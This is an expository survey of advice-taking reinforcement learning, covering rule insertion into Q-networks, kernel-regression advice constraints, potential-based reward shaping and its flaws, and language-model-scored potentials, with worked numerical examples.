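# Advice-taking reinforcement learning and Bayesian policy shaping, and what they teach about prompted reference policies

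## Background: learning from reward and learning from advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring more of it. In advice-taking reinforcement learning, the program also learns from a teacher, which is a person or sometimes another program with some knowledge of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. Examples include a written rule, a suggestion about the next move, and the word "wrong" after a bad move.

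People add advice because learning from reward alone is slow. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that a learner may need millions of samples before it plays a video game well. A few sentences from someone who knows the game could greatly reduce that number. But the advice may be wrong, perhaps in only one situation, and where it is wrong the learner should end up following the reward. Every method for combining the two determines how much reward evidence it takes to overrule the advice, whether or not its designers chose that amount deliberately.

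### Learning from reward

Suppose a delivery robot is looking for its charging dock. At each moment it is in a *state*, such as its position and battery level. It picks an *action*, such as turning left or right, and receives a *reward*, perhaps +10 for docking and −1 for every second on the way. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The robot tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

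Most of the methods for taking advice build on one further quantity. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the long-run reward the learner expects from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. A robot with correct Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It starts without them, and Q-learning is a standard way to estimate them. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the learner makes this correction:

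$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the gap between what the learner has just found and what it expected. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap by which the estimate moves. Suppose the robot's estimate for turning left is 2, the turn brings a reward of 1, the best Q-value at the next junction is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. This step implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the estimate rises from 2 to 2.26. Each step corrects only one estimate, here by a tenth of the gap. Information about a distant dock therefore spreads back one junction at a time, over many trips, which is a large part of why a good hint is useful.

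The learner must also try actions that look inferior, since its estimates may be wrong. One way is to take a random action every so often. Another, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), is Boltzmann or *softmax* choice, where better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

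The number τ is the *temperature*. With Q-values of 2 for left and 1 for right, the robot goes left 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 55% at 5, which is close to chance.

### A machine that learns by being told

The idea of telling a machine how to behave is about three decades older than Q-learning. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour a person could improve just by making statements to it. McCarthy had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to his and Minsky's account in an MIT progress report. The proposal rested on the idea that a program can learn only what someone could, in principle, tell it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it put on different features of a position, but McCarthy argued that no scheme at the time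 would discover an abstract principle of play, and that language was the only known way to express one.

McCarthy wanted most of the instruction to be in declarative sentences, because a statement of fact depends much less than a command on what came before it and on the state of the machine. The instructor would then need to know little about how the program works internally. In the worked example, the program is told that the speaker is at a desk at home, that the car is at home, that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that the speaker wants to be at the airport. It should deduce that the speaker should walk to the car and then drive. McCarthy largely left open how the program would pick out those few premises from everything else in its memory. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, replying at the symposium, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He also objected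 to the assumption, which he admitted he was caricaturing somewhat, that a machine will manage difficult tasks if someone specifies its program carelessly enough.

The distance between a sentence and a behaviour did turn out to be where much of the work lay. Two decades later Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, described a system that would take advice about the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain penalty cards. Out of this line of research came a general framework, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps:

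1. Request or receive the advice.
2. Convert it into an internal representation.
3. Make it usable ("operationalization").
4. Integrate it into what the program already knows.
5. Judge its value.

Even sound advice can be impossible to follow directly. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives the example of telling a Hearts player not to lead a suit in which some opponent has run out. The player can't apply this directly because the opponents' cards are hidden. A set of Cardiff lecture notes, *Example Learning System*, describes how a program called FOO handled the simpler advice to avoid taking points. FOO expanded "avoid" and "trick" into their definitions and derived that a player takes points by winning a trick that has points in it. But the player has to choose a card before knowing who will win the trick. After some further steps, FOO produced a rule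 the player could follow, which was to play a low card when following suit in a trick that might contain points. This rule is only a heuristic, because a low card can still win. Translating advice into a usable rule can therefore make it less reliable, even when the original advice was entirely correct.

According to the companion notes *Automated Advice Taking*, integration is difficult because new knowledge may duplicate or contradict the old. *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, a RAND publication, describes a cycle for the judging step, in which unwanted results prompt a search for the faulty piece of knowledge and then a repair.

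Reinforcement learning offers an easier way to judge advice, which is to use the reward. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), a person watches a Q-learner and occasionally writes it an instruction in a simple programming language. The system inserts the instruction directly into the function that the learner uses to value its actions, and the learner refines the advice as it continues to learn from reward. Nobody has to diagnose faults. But integrating the advice is no longer separate from judging it, because how strongly the designer writes the advice in determines how long learning from reward would take to undo it.

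### Kinds of advice

Some advice holds for the whole task, and the teacher can give it before learning starts. Najar and Chetouani call this *general advice*. It includes constraints, rules of thumb, if-then rules and step-by-step plans. The written instructions in a language model's prompt also fit this description. Other advice makes sense only in the state where the teacher gives it. For example, a robot can use the advice "turn left" only if it knows which junction the teacher means.

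Two forms of contextual advice matter most. A *suggested action* comes before the learner moves, and points to one action or narrows the choice to a few. *Evaluative feedback* comes after the move and judges it. It can be "right" or "wrong", a number between −1 and 1, a button press, or a signal from an EEG headset. If a state has five actions and only one is best, a trustworthy suggestion of one action identifies it, while a trustworthy "wrong" still leaves four candidates. Corrective feedback is a borderline case, because it names the action the learner should have taken and so works like a late suggestion. Another is a preference between two stretches of behaviour, which the survey counts as evaluative feedback.

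Demonstrations, by contrast, require the teacher to perform the task. The learner can use the recorded states and actions to imitate the expert directly or to infer the reward the expert was pursuing. Demonstrations provide rich information but require an expert, while evaluative feedback requires only someone who can tell good performance from bad. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares such a trainer to a sports coach who could never match the athlete but whose comments still help.

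In Najar and Chetouani's scheme, advice of any kind can enter the learner at four points: the reward, the value estimates, the policy, or the final choice of action. The entry point affects whether learning can overrule the advice. Ordinary Q-learning updates gradually overwrite a hint in the initial Q-values, but they don't change a rule that intervenes when the action is chosen, so that rule applies until a person or a schedule turns it off.

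### Measuring belief and disagreement

We need a common scale to compare the strength of advice and reward evidence. The *odds* of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If the robot gives probability 0.8 to left being the best turn, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.39, so opposite opinions of equal strength cancel when added.

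Under the softmax formula with two actions, the log-odds of choosing left equal the difference between the Q-values divided by the temperature. A method that adds a bonus of $b$ to the Q-value of the recommended action therefore raises the log-odds of that action by $b/\tau$. The same bonus has little effect on the choice at a high temperature but can nearly determine it at a low one.

For comparing whole policies there is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Given two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions, it is

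$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Let $p$ choose left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2, and let $q$ choose each with 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. It is zero when the two policies are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping $p$ and $q$ in this example gives about 0.22. It is infinite if $p$ sometimes takes an action that has probability zero under $q$, which matters when designers use the divergence as a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

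### Combining two sources of evidence

Suppose the robot's own experience makes left the best turn with probability 0.7, and the advice, taken alone, makes right the best turn with probability 0.8. What should the robot believe? Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, work through the same problem for astronomers who classify an object from two separate measurements. Write $a$ for "action $a$ is the best one here", $R$ for the record of rewards and $H$ for the advice. Bayes' theorem gives

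$$P(a \mid R,H) \propto P(R,H \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Now assume that the two sources are *conditionally independent*: for someone who already knew which action was best, the advice would give no further clue about the rewards. Then $P(R,H \mid a)$ splits into $P(R \mid a)\,P(H \mid a)$. Applying Bayes' theorem again to each factor turns it into a belief about the action, divided by the prior:

$$P(a \mid R,H) \propto \frac{P(a \mid R)\,P(a \mid H)}{P(a)}$$

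If every action was equally likely to be best at the outset (a *uniform prior*), the denominator is the same for all of them and can be ignored. We then multiply the two distributions and rescale the result so that it sums to 1. For the robot, left gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and right gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After rescaling, right has a probability of 0.63. In log-odds, multiplying becomes adding. The log-odds of right over left are 1.39 from the advice and −0.85 from experience, which sum to 0.54.

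Averaging the two distributions handles agreement badly, though it may look more cautious than multiplying them. If two sources each give the action "right" a probability of 0.8, the average is also 0.8, as though the second source had added nothing. The normalized product is 0.94, which is correct if the sources are independent evidence. If the second source is a copy of the first, the correct answer is still 0.8 and the product is too high. The product also double counts any prior that both sources already include. If each source reports 0.9 only because that was the prior, the product is 0.99, and it must be divided by the prior to return to 0.9.

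The rule combines beliefs about which action is best. A reinforcement learner's softmax policy is not quite such a belief, because its sharpness depends on a temperature that someone chose for exploration. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) therefore uses a form of Q-learning that tracks its own uncertainty, and multiplies the resulting policy by one inferred from human feedback. It represents trust in the human as a single probability, the consistency of the feedback.

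The addition rule lets us measure *prior strength*, which is how much evidence from reward it takes to overturn what the advice favours. Suppose left is the better turn, and each trip shifts the robot's log-odds by 0.1 towards left. If the advice gives right a probability of 0.8, the robot will favour left after 14 trips. If the designer had trusted the same adviser enough to set that probability to 0.99, it would take 46 trips. At a probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite, and no number of trips will make the robot favour left.

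## Rules written by people and built into the value function

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) introduced the instructable Q-learner that they extended in their 1996 article. It computes Q-values with a small neural network. The inputs describe what the agent senses, and each output is the Q-value of one action. *Hidden units* sit between the inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the *bias*), and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Most networks start with random weights and must learn useful hidden units from reward. Maclin and Shavlik add hidden units that already respond to the situation a rule describes.

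### Turning a rule into weights

The observer can write if-then rules, loops and plans of several steps. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the method, gives the example of a rule to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. For the first move, the system adds a hidden unit with links from the two conditions and a link to the "move east" output. The second move needs some memory, so a second unit takes as inputs whether the first unit was active one step ago and whether the last action was "move east". This second unit links to the "move north" output.

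The weights follow an earlier method called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which builds networks out of logical rules. Each condition that must hold gets the same positive weight ω, and the bias is −(P − ½)ω, where P is the number of such conditions. The sum is then positive only when all of them hold. To see this with illustrative numbers, let ω be 4 and let each condition be 1 when true and 0 when false. With two conditions the bias is −6, and the unit's output is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum:

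- Both conditions hold: z = 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, and the output is 0.88.
- One holds: z = −2, and the output is 0.12.
- Neither holds: z = −6, and the output is 0.002.

The link to "move east" has its own weight, $v$. If $v$ is 2, the rule adds 1.76 to the Q-value of moving east when both conditions hold, and 0.24 when only one does.

From then on these are ordinary weights, and learning from reward can change them. Suppose the rule is wrong, so that moving east is worth 0 while another action is worth 0.5, and the rest of the network contributes nothing to the value of moving east. The learner moves east because it estimates the value at 1.76, which is more than 0.5, and finds that the estimate was 1.76 too high. The correction to $v$ is the learning rate times the error times the unit's output. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all other weights held fixed, each try shrinks $v$ by about 8%, and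 after 16 tries the learner prefers the other action. If $v$ had started ten times larger, at 20, this would have taken 45 tries. The initial weight is thus the prior strength of the rule, but the tenfold increase adds only 29 tries because larger errors produce larger corrections.

The weight ω also determines how easily the learner can revise the conditions of the rule. Corrections to the weights on the conditions are proportional to the slope of the squashing function, which is 0.105 when z is 2. If ω were 10, z would be 5 and the slope 0.0066, so the same error would change those weights about one-sixteenth as much. A large ω therefore suits a rule with exactly the right conditions, but it makes a roughly correct rule hard to refine.

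Wrong advice against an action is harder to correct than wrong advice for one. A learner that follows a bad recommendation soon observes the poor results. If a rule wrongly lowers the value of a good action, the learner seldom takes that action, so it can discover the mistake only through exploration or experience of similar states.

### What the advice gained

Maclin and Shavlik tested the method in a simple video game. Gustafson's *Paper Review #5* (2000) describes a 7 × 7 grid on which the agent collects rewards, avoids obstacles, and tries to kill enemies without being captured. An episode ends with capture or after 500 steps. The agent can move or push in four directions, or do nothing. It senses how much of each surrounding sector is filled by each type of object.

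They trained agents for 1,000 episodes, inserted one of four sets of advice, and trained them for 2,000 more. The comparison agents had 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
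| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The gains in total reinforcement ranged from 30% to 52%, and all four were statistically significant. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many, and those with advice on being surrounded survived longest.

In a second experiment, the observer gave the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents converged to about the same reward each time, so an agent that had already trained for 2,000 episodes could still use a new rule. In their 1996 article, Maclin and Shavlik also found that more advice later in training could bring further gains, and that their method outperformed a naive technique for using advice.

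Gustafson objected that the extra units add weights to train, so the method might need more training data rather than less. The table is partial evidence against this, since the advised agents did better after the same number of episodes. If a rule was bad, Maclin and Shavlik relied on Q-learning to "wash out" its effect, and the observer could also counteract it with a new rule. But all four sets of advice raised the reward, so these results don't show how long a bad rule would last.

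### Advice as a constraint with a price

In the network, the designer sets the strength of a rule once, when inserting it. A later method, *knowledge-based kernel regression*, refits the whole value function at intervals, each time with a penalty for breaking the advice. Olvi Mangasarian, Shavlik and Edward Wild developed it for ordinary regression, and researchers then used it to advise reinforcement learners. In the method's original form, a soccer rule might be that the Q-value of shooting is at least 1 if the player is within 15 metres of the goal and has an angle of at least 25 degrees past the goalkeeper.

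Few people know what a Q-value of 1 means in a given task. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, therefore let the adviser state a preference, such as shooting over passing. If $x$ is the list of features describing the state, the rule has the form

$$Bx \le d \;\Rightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge m$$

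The matrix $B$ and vector $d$ encode the conditions, $p$ is the preferred action, $n$ is the other action, and $m$ is the margin between them. For the shooting rule, one row of $B$ selects the distance, with a limit of 15, and the other selects the negative of the angle, with a limit of −25.

In the version they tested, the Q-value of each action is a weighted sum of features, $Q_a(x) = w_a^\top x + b_a$. The learner finds the weights for all the actions together by solving

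$$\min \sum_a \big(\|w_a\|_1 + \nu|b_a| + C\|e_a\|_1\big) + \sum_i \big(\mu_1\|z_i\|_1 + \mu_2\zeta_i\big)$$

subject to the following, for every action $a$ and every piece of advice $i$:

$$-e_a \le A_a w_a + b_a - y_a \le e_a$$
$$-z_i \le w_p - w_n + B_i^\top u_i \le z_i$$
$$-d_i^\top u_i + \zeta_i \ge m_i - b_p + b_n, \qquad u_i,\zeta_i \ge 0$$

The first sum penalises complicated models and errors on the data. The rows of $A_a$ are states in which the learner took action $a$, $y_a$ holds the Q-values estimated from experience, and $e_a$ holds the errors. The second sum penalises violations of the advice. The variables $z_i$ and $\zeta_i$ are *slack variables*, which measure how far the solution is from satisfying the rule.

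The vector $u_i$ allows a few constraints to cover every state to which the rule applies. When both slacks are zero, the second constraint makes $w_p - w_n$ equal to $-B^\top u$. In any state where $Bx \le d$, the difference $(w_p - w_n)^\top x$ is therefore at least $-d^\top u$, and the third constraint ensures that the preferred action leads by at least $m$. With slack, the guaranteed lead falls to $m - \zeta - z^\top|x|$. The solver can satisfy a rule fully, partly, or not at all, whichever gives the lowest total.

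Maclin and colleagues set $C$ to 100 divided by the number of training examples, $\mu_1$ to 10 and $\mu_2$ to 100. They multiplied both advice penalties by $e^{-g/2500}$ after $g$ games. At the start, a shortfall of one unit in $\zeta$ adds a penalty of 100, the same as an average error of one unit over the training examples. That penalty falls to 37 after 2,500 games and to 1.8 after 10,000.

This schedule weakens good and bad advice at the same rate. Dividing by the number of examples also means that more data doesn't, by itself, count for more against the advice, though the share of the data that contradicts a rule does matter. Suppose a wrong rule covers 10% of an action's examples, and breaking it by one unit would improve the fit by one unit on each of them. The gain is 10, which exceeds the penalty on $\zeta$ after about 5,800 games. For a rule that covers 1% of the examples, it takes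 about 11,500. These figures are rough, because breaking the rule through the other slack may carry a smaller penalty. But they show that a mistake about rare situations can last much longer than a mistake about common ones.

Maclin and colleagues tested their method on BreakAway, a task in the RoboCup soccer simulator in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. A goal earned +2, a missed shot 0, and losing the ball or running out of time −1. Attackers who acted at random scored in fewer than 3% of games. Over ten runs of 25,000 games, learners with preference advice ended with significantly more reward than learners with advice about Q-values or with none. The researchers had not tried other values of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so the experiment is better evidence for this form of advice than for these particular penalties.

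They also did not test a deliberately wrong rule. Their learners explored on 2.5% of choices. If the learners picked evenly among the six actions when exploring, they would try an action that advice had wrongly ruled out about once in 240 choices, so that action might get very little data until the penalty had faded.

### Rules carried over from another task

A program can also supply the advice. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, used a program to derive rules from what a learner had mastered in one soccer task, then gave those rules to a learner in another. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, to find conditions under which an action had a high Q-value in the first task. It kept the best-scoring rule for each skill. From KeepAway, where a team tries to hold on to the ball,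 it might learn to pass when the teammate is more than 14 metres away and an opponent is within 7. A person then matched the players and objects in the first task to those in the second.

Even a rule that was right in the first task can mislead in the second. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009) point out that a good pass in KeepAway only has to keep possession, while an attacker in BreakAway also has to get closer to the goal. They therefore treat the rules as soft constraints and reduce the penalty for breaking them as the learner gains experience.

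Advice gave learners a temporary advantage in BreakAway with three attackers against two opponents. Learners without advice took about 2,000 games to reach their final level, which was a goal in roughly half of their games. One human rule about when to shoot gave learners a significant advantage until about game 1,750. With transferred rules, the advantage lasted until about game 1,500 when the source was an easier version of BreakAway, 1,750 when it was a task about moving the ball downfield, and 2,750 when it was KeepAway. The last two results combine transferred rules with human ones, because the downfield task and KeepAway involve no shooting and Torrey and colleagues wrote the shooting advice by hand. The longer advantage with KeepAway therefore can't be attributed to transfer alone.

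### From English to rules

All these methods require someone to write in a formal language. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues tried to remove that requirement in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004). They took 500 instructions in CLANG, a formal language that teams used in a RoboCup coaching competition, and wrote English versions. A program learned from these pairs to translate English into CLANG phrase by phrase. In "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action, then joins the two into a rule. About a third of its translations of new sentences were completely correct, and most of the rest were largely correct.

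That leaves many rules with at least one error, and a small error can reverse a rule or point it at the wrong player. The experiments on learning did not test what such errors would do, since the learners received rules already written in CLANG. (Language models can now take the English text directly, as a later section explains.)

Kuhlmann and colleagues put the rules in a separate *advice unit*. When a rule applies, the unit outputs 2.0 for an action the rule recommends, or -2.0 for an action it warns against. The learner adds this number to its own estimate of the action's value and chooses by the total. The advice determines the choice between two actions whenever the learner's own estimates differ by less than 2.0. The advice unit never changes, but the learner can cancel a bad rule by lowering its own estimate for that action by the same amount.

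This arrangement lets a rule refer to things that the learner's features leave out. That is convenient when the rule is right, but it could make a wrong rule harder to cancel. If the learner can't tell the states where the rule applies from those where it doesn't, lowering its estimate where the rule applies will also lower it where the rule doesn't.

They tested four rules in KeepAway, with five runs for each rule and five without advice:

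- **Hold** the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. This consistently improved performance, though it didn't make learning faster.
- **Pass to another quadrant** of the field if a teammate is there and no opponent is. This also helped.
- **Pass along an open lane.** The improvement was smaller.
- **Don't pass along the edges** of the field. This gave no consistent benefit, although one run seemed to profit from it.

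Combining rules usually gave worse results than using one of them alone, though still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that rules recommending different actions in the same state cancel each other out. Because every rule adds a bonus of the same size, the designer can't mark one rule as more reliable than another.

### Advice that only guides exploration

Advice can also influence where the learner explores without entering its value estimates. *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment. R-MAX treats any action it hasn't tried often enough in a state as earning the maximum possible reward, so in practice it heads for the nearest such action.

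The advice is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which can express requirements about the order of events, such as "get the key, then go to the door, and always avoid nails". The system converts the formula into small automata that track how much of the advice the agent has carried out. A function written in advance estimates how many more steps the agent would need after each action to carry out the next part of the advice. In a grid, this function can count squares and ignore walls.

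The agent then heads for the unknown action that seems closest to making progress on the advice, rather than the nearest one. It avoids actions that would break the advice as long as it can reach other unknown actions. When it can't, it explores the discouraged ones too. At the end, it computes its policy from the learned model and the real rewards, without using the advice.

This is why wrong advice can't permanently prevent the learner from finding an optimal policy. In a deterministic world, one try reveals what an action does in a given state. The agent keeps exploring until it knows every transition it can reach, so with enough steps its model is exact and its policy optimal. For worlds with chance events, an earlier version of the work, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues), stated that the method converges to a near-optimal policy.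 The 2018 paper presents this only as an expectation that needs further investigation.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested deliberately bad advice on a grid of 25 by 50 squares. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping on nails, and earned 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. When advised to visit every nail, the agent did poorly at first but still converged to an optimal policy. Agents given good advice, which was to get the key, quickly found a decent policy. But they took longer than ordinary R-MAX to find the best one, because they passed over nearby unexplored squares on the way to the key.

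They also tested ten random maps, each with four rooms and with holes that carried a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. Ordinary R-MAX never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Agents given the correct but incomplete advice to get the keys and go to the doors also never reached it, because they always fell into a hole first. Adding advice to avoid holes and nails gave the best results. The convergence guarantee helps little in practice on maps like these, because it applies only once the agent has explored everything it can reach, and it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before then.

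## Feedback converted into reward or into a bonus on actions

Many people who couldn't write a rule for a robot can watch it and press one button for good moves and another for bad ones. A reinforcement learner works with numbers, so the designer has to decide what number each press becomes and where in the learner to add it.

### Extra reward and the loop problem

The obvious way to use feedback is to add it to the reward. If $R$ is the environment's reward and $F$ is the extra reward, the learner trains on $R + F$. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move from the last position to the goal earns 100. If a trainer encourages progress by adding 3 points for every move right along the row, riding straight from the leftmost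 position to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But moving right and then left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the bicycle to where it was. Without discounting, the learner can always earn more by repeating this loop, so it never has a reason to finish. Discounting helps only if it is strong enough. Riding to the goal earns more at a discount factor of 0.99, but looping forever earns more at 0.999.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). Their learner had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and received an extra point for each move right or down.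 Those moves lead towards the goal, but the learner got worse over time as it found ways to collect the points without reaching the goal.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a restriction on the extra reward removes this danger. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ(s), and pays the learner only for discounted changes in potential:

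$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0. With no discounting, a move right still earns an extra 3 points, but a move left now loses 3. The loop therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without a bonus.

The same cancellation happens on every path. Adding up the discounted extra reward from state $s_0$ onwards gives

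$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first. The total depends on where the learner starts and not on what it does. The optimal Q-values with and without the extra reward therefore satisfy

$$Q^*_{R+F}(s,a) = Q^*_R(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best, however poorly the potentials are chosen. The argument requires bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1. If episodes end, the final state must also have a potential of zero, or its term will remain in the sum of shaping rewards.

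Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can't rely on any other form of extra reward to preserve the optimum. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar theorem to Porteus in 1975.

The theorem covers the final policy but not how long the learner takes to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) shows what the potential does during learning. It compares two Q-learners with the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward, while the other receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Wiewiora proved by induction that every update changes both sets of Q-values by the same amount. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as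 in softmax choice. A potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state, which ordinary learning overwrites.

Poor initial Q-values can still slow learning. In goal-reaching tasks, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if Q-values start too low, but in deterministic environments it stays polynomial if they start too high. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. In a grid where moves succeeded about 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

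### From potentials to advice about actions

A potential on states can't express "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials on pairs of states and actions:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The extra reward now shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, which could change their order. To undo this, the learner adds the potential back when choosing an action, so it picks the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

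The size of Φ sets the strength of the prior, as a rule's initial weight did in Maclin and Shavlik's network. For example, if a learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and has already learned that one action is worth 0.5, it abandons a worthless action after 7 tries when the worthless action's potential is 1, and after 29 tries when that potential is 10.

These potentials are easy to get wrong. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, consider a potential of 1 for one desirable action in one state and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, a learner that takes this action receives an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the behaviour the designer wanted. Adding Φ back when the learner chooses an action compensates for this penalty, but if the designer forgets that step, the learner is trained against the advice. If the next action is also recommended, the extra reward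 is 1 − 1 = 0, which gives the learner no signal.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to state the extra reward directly. In their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, the learner trains a second value function alongside Q, using the negative of the expert's reward $R^{\text{expert}}$:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \eta\big(-R^{\text{expert}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big)$$

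Here η is a learning rate. Once Φ has settled, $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the expert's reward on average. In a task where a cart balances a pole for up to 10,000 steps, advice to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning raised the final average from 5,115 steps to 9,982. Using the same advice as a fixed potential gave 8,618 steps when the researchers tuned the discount factor for it, but only 80 when they kept the discount factor that suited the ordinary learner.

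They also believed that the method could not change the optimal policy. In their derivation, the extra reward shifted the Q-values by the potential at the start of learning, $\Phi_0$, so no correction was needed if Φ started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. When the extra rewards are summed, the terms cancel to leave the potential at the time the learner visits the state, $\Phi_t$, and by then Φ is no longer zero. The shift is $\Phi_0$ only for the first state and action of the whole training run.

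They confirmed this on a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner with dynamic advice never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding $\Phi_t$ back when choosing each action fixed that, but it also made good advice harmful. Positive advice makes $\Phi$ more negative as training goes on. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the learner's extra reward was based on earlier values closer to zero. The difference counts against the recommended action, and learners with good advice learned more slowly than learners with none.

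Behboudian and colleagues then gave up on changing the reward. In *policy invariant explicit shaping*, the learner trains Q on the environment's reward alone, trains Φ separately as before, and picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The minus sign is there because Φ learns from the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, so after $C$ episodes it reaches zero and the advice no longer affects the choice. Bad advice therefore can't alter the policy the learner eventually settles on, as long as the learner keeps exploring. This version found the optimum despite the bad expert and learned faster with good advice, both on the larger grid and on the pole-balancing task.

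The drawback is that $C$ must also be chosen. On the small grid, the best $C$ was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Behboudian and colleagues chose these values by comparing learning curves, but a first-time user would need to know in advance whether the advice was good. The schedule also decays at the same rate regardless of what the learner discovers.

### Scores from a language model as potentials

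A language model can score almost any state described to it, which makes it an easy source of potentials. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model splits an instruction into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the current state has progressed towards the current subgoal $g$. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is this score times a constant $c$, and the extra reward is $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$. Other systems, such as Text2Reward and Eureka, have the model write reward code directly, so the guarantee of the 1999 theorem does not apply to them.

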